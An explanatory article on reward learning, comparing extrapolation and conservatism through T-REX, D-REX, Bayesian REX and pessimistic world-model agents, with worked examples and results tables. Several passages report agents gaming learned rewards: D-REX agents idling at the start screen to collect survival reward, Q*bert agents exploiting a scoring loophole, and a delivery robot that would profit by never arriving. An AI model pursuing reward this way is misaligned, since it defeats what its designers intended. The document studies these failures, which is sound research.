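# Reward Conservatism and Exceeding Human-Demonstrated Performance

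## Learning what people want, and what to do where they have shown nothing

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their actions or their choices between examples. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

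People can show a system only some of the situations it might bring about, and a capable system will eventually be able to reach others. Its designer can then choose between reward extrapolation and reward conservatism. Extrapolation means trusting the learned reward on behaviour that is better than or different from anything in the examples. Conservatism means giving low value to states and actions the examples don't cover, or avoiding them.

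### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r$ attaches a number to each state (in some versions, to each action or transition), and the return of a policy is the expected sum of those numbers over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

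$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied $r$. Imitation learning copies what people do instead of using $r$. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system trains on recorded pairs of state and action to predict the action from the state.

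Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A recovered reward can score states that the demonstrator never visited, which a record of actions cannot do. But the standard methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) that poor demonstrations therefore produce a system that performs badly, because the method treats the demonstrator's mistakes as part of the aim.

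A third kind of evidence is comparison. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

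$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward function until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible, and reinforcement learning then optimises behaviour for the learned reward.

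An advantage of comparisons is that people only need to recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the raters could hardly have demonstrated by controlling its joints themselves. Chatbot training now uses the same formula, with two answers to one prompt in place of the two clips. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats the learned reward as at best a proxy for the real objective, and one that needs some limit on how strongly training optimises it.

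### Why many rewards fit the same evidence

Ng and Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. A single strict preference rules out the all-zero reward, which implies indifference, but many other reward functions remain.

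More data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain even with infinite demonstrations or comparisons. Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no decision, and if the goal is only to find the best policy, any reward with the same best policies as the true one is good enough.

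Some of the ambiguity that preference comparisons leave in a reward function is harmful. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example. Suppose a delivery robot receives −1 for every step until the parcel arrives, which gives it a reason to hurry. If 2 is added to every step, the robot receives +1 for each step before arrival and does best by never arriving. When people compare two clips of equal length, the added amount cancels and the Bradley-Terry probabilities are identical under both rewards, so no number of such comparisons would reveal which reward the robot has.

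The ambiguity that matters most for extrapolation is about the reward of states that nobody has visited. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator's trajectories barely constrain the reward of states that were reachable but unvisited. The only constraint is that no detour through those states may earn more reward than the route the demonstrator took. They also find that if the system learns in one environment and acts in another with very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer one kind of fit over another. These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, neither of which real projects have.

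### A delivery robot at speed 6

Suppose a firm shows its delivery robot three trips, at speeds 1, 2 and 3, and ranks the faster trips higher. The robot can drive at any whole speed up to 6. Each trip gets one score, which depends only on its speed $v$. There are three candidate rewards. People might like speed ($r = v$), they might like speed 3 in particular ($r = -\lvert v-3\rvert$), or they might like speed only up to 3, the fastest shown ($r = v$ up to 3 and $r = 0$ above it).

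| Learned reward | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 6 | Speed the robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = v$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| $r = -\lvert v-3\rvert$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| $r = v$ up to 3, then 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Within the demonstrated range, each reward rises by exactly one point per step, so all three predict that a person will prefer speed 3 to speed 2 with probability 73%, and speed 3 to speed 1 with probability 88%. They fit the rankings equally well, and they still will if the firm ranks more trips at those speeds.

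*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that ambiguity about the reward falls exponentially as rankings accumulate. Where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\log_2(1/(1-x/100))$ random constraints are enough to remove $x$ percent of the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99%. This result depends on the constraints being random. Rankings that all come from speeds of 3 or less constrain the reward at those speeds but leave it as ambiguous as before at speed 6.

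So the designer has to decide on other grounds, and either choice can lose a lot of reward. If faster is better at every speed the robot can reach, the robot that trusts $r = v$ earns 6 per trip and the cautious one earns only 3, for as long as the firm runs it. If the robot crashes above speed 5, the first robot is wrecked on its first trip while the cautious one goes on earning 3. Even then, the cautious robot loses 2 per trip, because it could have safely earned 5 at speed 5.

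Let $p$ be the probability of a crash at speed 6, and $C$ the damage it would cause, in the same units as the reward. Speed 6 has a higher expected reward than speed 3 only if $6(1-p) - pC > 3$, which simplifies to $p < 3/(6+C)$. With damage of 100, the threshold is just under 3%. The ranking of slow trips gives no information about $p$ or $C$.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a similar case in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot then meets lava, which the reward does not mention. A robot that followed the reward literally would go straight through the lava. Their method treats two rewards as equally likely if they would have produced similar behaviour in training, then plans cautiously to avoid risk. In their experiments, the robot goes around the lava. The navigation system in *Risk Averse Bayesian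 Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) likewise avoids terrain, such as water, that its demonstrations never included.

Weighting the candidates equally would also keep the delivery robot slow. Compared with speed 3, speed 6 is worth +3 under the first reward and −3 under each of the others, an average of −1. But the result depends on which candidates the designer thought to list. If the list included two more that keep increasing past speed 3 as $r = v$ does, the average would be positive. A planner that considers only the worst candidate stays at speed 3 with either list.

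In the third reward, using zero to express ignorance can go wrong, because Bradley-Terry fixes only the differences between scores and the zero point is a convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason. Shifting the three demonstrated scores in the same way makes them −1, 0 and 1, so a default of zero makes speed 6 as good as speed 2. Subtracting 10 from the original scores instead would make speed 6 the best option on the list. A designer who wants caution has to score unknown options low relative to the ones people have shown.

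The obvious solution is to ask people. A single comparison between speeds 6 and 3 would give strong evidence for or against $r = v$, because people should prefer the faster trip 95% of the time under that reward and 5% of the time under the other two. But to answer, a person has to see or imagine a trip at speed 6. If the robot does crash at that speed, showing them a real trip means causing a crash, and someone who can only imagine the trip may not think of the crash.

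### Three senses of doing better than the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum also define a policy $\hat\pi$ as going beyond the demonstrator if its return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and as going beyond the best demonstration if its return exceeds that of every demonstration. The definition is clear, but it groups together achievements that require very different things of a learned reward.

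A system can outperform the people it learns from by pursuing the same aim with fewer mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that beat the players whose games they learned from. Each model picks its most probable move, which averages out errors that different players make in different places. The paper does not claim that the models reason in new ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with simulated experts, each of which knew only 20% of the facts about an invented world. A small language model trained on a hundred of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Averaging does not remove errors that the experts share. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outdo its sources: relying on whichever expert knows the topic, and combining facts that are spread across different experts. Models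 trained only to imitate can do all of this without anyone having to guess the value of an unfamiliar outcome.

A system can also reach the demonstrated goal by a route that nobody showed it. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people steered a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick controls only some axes at a time, so the demonstrations are slow and jerky, while the arm itself can move all its joints at once. The paper's method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds under imitation. The end state appeared in the demonstrations, but the states along the shortcut did not. An earlier method from the same family fails here because it trains the score of anything outside the demonstrations towards zero, which in effect rewards the arm for staying on the slow path.

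Li and colleagues assume that the operators were doing the best the joystick allowed, which is reasonable in their laboratory. But an operator who takes a longer path to avoid a glass of water may leave much the same record as one whose joystick did not allow the shorter path. Taking the shorter path is an improvement only in the second case.

Finally, a system can bring about an outcome that nobody has experienced, such as a human lifespan of 200 years. No demonstration shows such a life, and nobody has lived one and compared it with an ordinary life. The backflip was easier because the raters could recognise a good one even though they could not perform it. People could judge a very long life, or a society arranged around such lives, only after it came about, when it might be hard to go back.

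The dispute between extrapolation and conservatism grows as a system moves further from what people demonstrated. There is little to dispute when the system only makes fewer mistakes, because the right answer was already in the data or could be put together from it. If the system takes a new route, the learned reward has to be right about that route, and if it pursues a new outcome, the reward has to be right about the outcome as well, based only on evidence from other cases.

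Researchers take four positions on what a system should do where people have not shown what they want. Some extrapolate, fitting a reward to the differences between better and worse behaviour and optimising it to exceed the best example, as Brown and colleagues do with their ranking method T-REX. Pessimists have the system choose the action whose worst plausible outcome is best, and let it defer to a human mentor when it is unsure. Others do not try to judge unfamiliar outcomes and instead keep the system close to a reference policy, usually an imitation of what people would have done. Methods like that of Li and colleagues fall between these, extending the reward to new states only when those states lie between ones the system can already score with confidence.

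## Inferring the intention behind imperfect demonstrations

The case for extrapolation starts from the fact that people can often judge a task better than they can perform it. Someone with a tremor might teach a robot arm to pour tea by guiding it by hand. They spill a little every time, and they know the spilling is a mistake. A system that clones the recorded movements will spill too. Standard inverse reinforcement learning may do no better, because it can treat the shaking as part of the aim. Some versions allow for occasional mistakes, but the tremor affects every pour.

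Now suppose the same person records a dozen pours and sorts them from worst to best. The better pours spill less tea, so a reward that explains the order will favour less spilling. A clean pour will then score highest, even though no recording shows one. Brown and colleagues built T-REX on this idea. It learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, even if that reward rates all of them poorly.

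If this is right, cautiously keeping a system close to what people demonstrated preserves their good judgement but also their mistakes, including ones they would be glad to lose.

Rankings also carry information about bad options. Suppose a driver always takes the best of three roads. The second road is a little slower, and the third ends at a collapsed bridge. A reward of 1 for the first road and 0 for the other two explains her behaviour perfectly. This reward is harmless while the first road is open, but gives no reason to prefer the second road to the third if the first one closes. In their paper on D-REX, the successor to T-REX, Brown and colleagues use a similar three-option example to prove that a reward can make the expert's choice optimal and still miss an arbitrarily large difference between the alternatives. A ranking of all three trips would show which alternative is worse, but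 it requires an example of the bad trip, real or imagined.

### From ranked games to a trained agent

T-REX stands for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. A trajectory is the record of states visited in one attempt at a task, such as one game of Breakout. T-REX uses only the states, so it can learn from video without knowing which buttons the player pressed.

T-REX starts from a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best. In the main Atari experiments, these came from an artificial agent rather than human players. Brown and colleagues trained the agent on the game's score with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved copies at intervals while it was still bad at the game. They recorded 12 playthroughs of each game and ranked them by score. They then masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the reward network could not use them.

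Twelve games give only 66 pairs, very little data for a neural network, so T-REX cuts the games into snippets. For most titles, Brown and colleagues sampled 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, and ranked the snippets in each pair the same way as the games they came from. Some of these rankings are wrong because a worse game can contain stretches of better play. They also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. That suits most Atari titles, but it is an assumption the designers made about the task.

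The network gives each state $s$ a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Summing over a snippet $\tau$ gives a predicted return $\hat R_\theta(\tau)$. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

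The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the better snippet one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

In the last step, PPO trains a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames. Nobody supervises this stage, and the agent has no access to the real score.

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that a ranking loss of this kind does not imply that the top-ranked trajectory gets the maximum reward. This leaves room to improve on the best example, but it also means the loss does not determine which behavior, if any, gets a higher reward. The delivery robot's three candidate rewards would all have the same loss, so the network and its training would determine which one T-REX learned.

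### What T-REX achieved

These results are from 2019 and used games and simulated robots that were standard tests at the time. Brown and colleagues ran T-REX first with rankings taken from the real score, and then with rankings from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched the same games two at a time and chose the better of each pair. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

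| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Accuracy of crowd rankings | T-REX, ranked by crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
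| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With demonstrations ranked by game score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Two imitation methods trained for comparison, a form of behavioural cloning and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), did not beat the best demonstration in any game. GAIL trains an agent until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The comparison somewhat favours T-REX, since earlier tests had found that methods like GAIL fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations.

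T-REX's demonstrations were also easier to exceed because they were so poor. Exceeding a beginner is a much weaker achievement than exceeding an expert, even when the percentage gain is very large. An earlier system by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) learned from 3,400 preference labels and from demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. It exceeded its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but it outscored T-REX in four of the seven games that both systems played. In Enduro, T-REX scored seven times as high as its best demonstration but still below the demonstration that Ibarz and colleagues had started with.

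The best evidence that T-REX learned something about the intended goal comes from testing its learned reward on play far better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the reward agreed well with the real score in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

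The agreement was weaker in the other three games. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the agent lost narrowly. In Hero, a maze game with several goals, the agent scored nothing, far worse than if it had copied the best demonstration, which scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attributed this to poor extrapolation and the game's greater complexity.

The results were similar on simulated robots meant to run forward as fast as possible. Brown and colleagues gave T-REX the worst trajectories from early training, in stages of increasing quality. A two-legged robot called HalfCheetah covered 46.9 units of distance after learning from demonstrations that covered at most 12.5, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. HalfCheetah crawled in the demonstrations, and after training it still crawled, but faster. T-REX had therefore learned from the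 ranking that faster was better, but the robot kept the demonstrated gait. A four-legged robot called Ant did much worse, covering 7.3 units when its best demonstration had covered 54.6.

### Beginners and crowd workers

Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on 12 recordings of human novices playing each of five games, again ranked by score. The agent scored higher than the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 for the agent, 875 for the novice), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It scored lower in Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600). Like Hero, both of these games require navigating mazes while balancing several objectives.

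The crowd-worker test is closer to real use, because people have no score to rank demonstrations by when the goal is hard to write down. Six workers judged each pair, and Brown and colleagues kept the majority answer, dropping ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. They report that the resulting rankings were 63 to 88% accurate, although Enduro, at 58.6%, falls below that range. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

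Ranking accuracy alone does not explain which games T-REX succeeded on. It succeeded on Beam Rider with 63% of pairs ranked correctly but failed on Pong with almost 80%. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, where Brown and colleagues could control the errors, T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. The pattern of the errors probably matters as well as their number. If workers misrank two playthroughs of nearly equal quality, the learned reward suffers little, but if they consistently prefer something irrelevant, such as a flashier screen, the reward will extrapolate that preference.

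T-REX can also work without being given a ranking if the demonstrations come from an agent that is still learning. Brown and colleagues sorted the robot demonstrations by when the agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. In most cases the results were comparable to those with true rankings.

### D-REX and the use of noise

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues removed the need for ranked demonstrations with D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation. It clones the demonstrator's behaviour from ten demonstrations per Atari game, or a single trajectory for each simulated robot. It then deliberately worsens the clone's performance by making it take a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. For Atari, Brown and colleagues recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 2% random actions to 100%. D-REX assumes that less noise means better play,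 ranks the recordings by noise level, and passes them to T-REX.

In the tea example, this would mean jerking the robot arm at random and finding that more tea spills on the table. Spilling decreases from random motion to the original demonstration, and the learned reward extrapolates this trend beyond the demonstration. Features that are equally common at every noise level get little weight.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes them worse. Brown and colleagues checked the second assumption on nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise. But a consistent mistake is harder for D-REX to handle than for T-REX. If the person keeps pouring into the wrong cup, noise will make the arm pour into that cup less often, and D-REX will infer that the wrong cup was the goal. A human ranking could correct this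 if at least one pour went into the right cup.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. The gains were 77% and 418% on the two simulated robots. For the seven Atari games, Brown and colleagues also trained an agent on a reward of +1 for every step it stayed in the game, a reward that contains no information about the demonstrator.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of +1 per step |
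|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The agent rewarded only for surviving also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. D-REX's success in those three games is therefore weak evidence that it had inferred the demonstrator's intention. Its results in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in both by doing nothing, and the survival reward was useless there.

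D-REX also needed a fix from its designers. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen collecting it forever. Brown and colleagues added recordings in which the player did nothing and ranked them last. They could do this because they had seen the failure happen, and it had wasted only some computing time.

### Did anyone want the Q\*bert trick?

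Both methods made their largest gains in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of stairs and changes their colour. The T-REX agent found a repeatable way to score points by making an enemy called Coily jump off the edge, which no demonstration showed. The D-REX agent used what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole in the game, which allows nearly infinite points.

Both agents succeeded by the experiments' standard. The demonstrators were agents trained on the score, which was also used for evaluation, so more points were better however the agent got them. But someone who recorded a few games to show a system how to play Q\*bert might well have wanted it to clear the stairs, while others would be delighted by the trick. A ranking of poorly played games is consistent with either intention, because in those games the player who clears more stairs also tends to score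 more.

There is also reason to doubt that the learned reward explains the high scores in Q\*bert. Brown and colleagues found that the T-REX reward agreed poorly with the real score on better games, and they call the agent's success surprising. Crowd rankings that got about a quarter of the pairs wrong led to twice the score that correct rankings did. The survival reward alone led to three quarters of the D-REX score. Almost any reward that keeps an agent playing seems to lead PPO to a high score in Q\*bert.

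This weakens the headline results but does not overturn them. Leaving out Q\*bert, D-REX improved on the best Atari demonstrations by 39% on average, even counting the loss in Pong. T-REX's gains in Breakout and Enduro came with rewards that did track the score on better play. But Q\*bert shows that a high return under the true reward, the usual test of these methods, can result from a lucky accident rather than an inferred intention. The test can also err in the other direction, since a reward can rank recorded behaviour well and still fail once an agent optimises it.

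### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper gives a theorem about when a learned reward is good enough. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The features can be as complicated as the last layer of a neural network. The true reward differs from the learned one by some error $e(s)$ in each state. Then the trained policy is certain to beat the average demonstration if

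$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > e_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert e\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the return of the best possible policy minus the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. On the right, $\lVert e\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute error in any state. The term $e_\Phi$ measures how differently the trained policy and the best possible one behave, using the largest difference between their discounted totals for any feature.

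The proof bounds how much true return the trained policy could lose compared with the best one. The difference in features between the two policies accounts for at most $e_\Phi$ of this loss, and errors in the learned reward account for the rest. In the worst case, the best policy spends all its time where the learned reward is too low, and the trained policy spends all its time where it is too high. The reward errors can then add $2\lVert e\rVert_\infty$ to the loss at every step, which sums to $2\lVert e\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ over discounted time. If the total loss is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy, the trained policy still outperforms the demonstrator.

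Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and true rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. A policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so no shortfall can exceed 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the second term is $2 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 10$. The trained policy is then certain to outperform any demonstrator whose average return is more than $10 + e_\Phi$ below the best possible. A demonstrator with an average return of 40 against a possible 100 falls short by 60, so it meets this condition whenever $e_\Phi$ is below 50.

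The margin shrinks as the demonstrator improves. A demonstrator who averages 95 falls short by only 5, so the reward would have to be accurate to within 0.025 in every state, even if $e_\Phi$ were zero. The theorem is therefore most useful when the demonstrators are worst, which fits the experiments, and is of little use for surpassing experts.

It is also very sensitive to states outside the data. If the learned reward is correct everywhere except in one unvisited state, where it is wrong by 0.5, the second term is 100. No shortfall can exceed 100, so the condition is impossible to meet.

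The proof supports a slightly weaker condition than the one stated. Before its final simplification, it uses the gap between the highest and lowest error, which here is 0.5 rather than 1, so a shortfall above $50 + e_\Phi$ would be enough. If the trained policy is optimal for the learned reward, the $e_\Phi$ term can also be dropped, because the best policy cannot outscore it on the learned reward. But if the error in that one state is 1, meaning that a worthless state gets the maximum reward, even the weaker condition cannot guarantee anything.

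An agent could find the overvalued state and stay there, much as some D-REX agents stayed at the start screen. Rankings reduce the error in states like those in the recordings, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every state the agent could reach.

Extrapolation can still succeed when the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the agent may never reach the state where its reward is wrong. A designer also can't check the condition beforehand, because measuring the error requires the true reward. The theorem is most useful for showing that a defender of extrapolation must believe either that the reward is nearly right even where nobody has tested it, or that the agent won't go there.

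### What later work built on T-REX and D-REX

A ranking gives the order of the demonstrations but not the distance between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) showed in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, as a result, D-REX's loss with three noise levels always places the middle trajectory halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore produce the same three scores as 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise hardly affects most behaviour.

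Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases in ten tasks and found that an S-shaped curve fits the decline closely. Their method estimates this curve for each task and trains the reward to match it. The resulting rewards correlated at about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. They also used the method to teach a real robot a table tennis stroke demonstrated by a person. The robot returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than in the demonstrations. A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), looked for more systematic ways to produce bad examples. A walking robot that moves backwards, for instance, earns less reward than one that moves at random.

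*TROFI* (2025) uses the T-REX loss almost unchanged, but more cautiously. It learns a reward from a ranked part of a fixed dataset and uses that reward to label the rest, so the reward only has to score states already in the dataset. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead encourages the agent to explore where it is uncertain, while keeping it near the expert. The paper attributes its gains partly to tasks in which seeking novelty happens to increase reward, much as staying alive did in Q\*bert.

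Some recent work does not use rankings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory behind T-REX and D-REX guarantees better performance but not recovery of the right reward. The paper constructs cases in which a ranking method keeps a fixed error even though another method could make the error arbitrarily small with the same data. Rankings also fail when several people are equally good at different things, because there is no order to learn from.

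Instead of a ranking, Kim and colleagues ask for a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. They tested this in a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, and measured how far the truly best route fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while a standard method that pools all the data stayed at about 0.55. The limits have to be correct, though, and if nobody knows them, the designer has to tune them by trial and error. Kim and colleagues also suggest penalizing rewards that make unvisited actions look optimal, which adds a form of reward conservatism to a method for outperforming demonstrators.

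Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use only the knowledge of which demonstrator produced which data. They assume that each demonstrator mixes optimal and poor actions in a different, unknown proportion. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrators apart, and the method uses the differences to separate the optimal actions from the poor ones. The data alone cannot show which group is the optimal one, so an expert has to check at least one example. When only about 10% of the data was optimal, the trained agents outscored all the methods that had to use the full mixture. But the optimal actions were already in the data, so the agents improved by making fewer mistakes. The scoring model also trains on the agent's own behaviour as examples of what not to reward, which discourages high scores for anything the demonstrators did not do.

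The demonstrators in all of these methods could have done better with more skill. When equipment limits demonstrators instead, as it did the joystick operators Li and colleagues studied, we may learn little from ranking their attempts about what the robot could do without the joystick.

T-REX and D-REX also produce a single reward, with no indication of how many others fit the rankings equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Bayesian REX. It trains a network to describe each state with a small number of features, freezes the network, and samples many weightings of those features according to how well each explains the rankings. This produced 100,000 candidate rewards in five minutes on a laptop. A designer can then evaluate a policy under all of them and compute a lower bound on its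 return at, say, 95% confidence. A policy that exploits a quirk in one reward should do badly under some of the others, and Brown and colleagues propose using these bounds to detect such behaviour.

The candidate rewards can differ only on things the frozen features capture. If no feature distinguishes a delivery at speed 6 that ends in a crash from one that does not, each of the 100,000 rewards will give both trips the same score.

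## Acting only where the worst plausible case is acceptable

A designer who worries about crashes can make sure the learned reward has a feature for them, but this works only for failures the designer has thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, observe that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so designers cannot program an agent to avoid everything on such a list. They propose that an agent should instead avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before.

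The effects of an unprecedented event may be permanent, but most learning theory assumes that an agent can make up for any error later and is therefore free to try everything. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

The simplest way to respect precedent is to allow only those actions that a person has already taken in the same state. Cohen and Hutter think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, and an action that was safe before may not be safe now. For example, driving safely down a street in July doesn't show that it is safe to do so in January. The agent therefore needs to judge which differences from the past matter.

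### How the pessimistic agent chooses

At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment supplies the reward, whereas T-REX infers one from rankings. The agent still has to predict the reward in situations it has not reached, which it does with world-models. A world-model $\nu$ gives a probability for each possible observation and reward, given the whole history so far and the next action.

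The agent starts with a weight for every world-model, and the weights add up to 1. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. This shifts weight toward the models that predicted better. The updated weights are called the posterior.

Next, the agent adds models to a set, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This top set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, contains every model the agent treats as plausible. A higher $\beta$ admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

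Finally, the agent considers each policy $\pi$ and finds the model in the top set under which that policy does worst. It picks the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the policy's expected discounted return from that point on, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to keep it between 0 and 1. The rule discourages exploration because it assumes the worst case. Cohen and Hutter adapted it from an earlier agent that assumed the best case to encourage exploration.

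### Three world-models and one new action

Suppose an agent has three world-models and has to choose between a familiar action and a new one. Each model predicts a fixed reward per step for each action.

| World-model | Weight | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An agent that averaged over the models would take the new action, because that action's expected reward is $0.92 \times 0.9 = 0.828$. For a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$, model A covers only 0.90 of the weight, so the agent adds B, which brings the total to 0.98. The new action's lowest value across these two models is 0 and the familiar action's is 0.6, so the agent takes the familiar action. With $\beta = 0.85$, model A is enough on its own, and the agent takes the new action.

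Model B has no effect on the choice when $\beta$ is below 0.90 but determines it once $\beta$ reaches 0.90. If B and C swapped weights, the agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would take the new action, because its top set would then contain only A and C.

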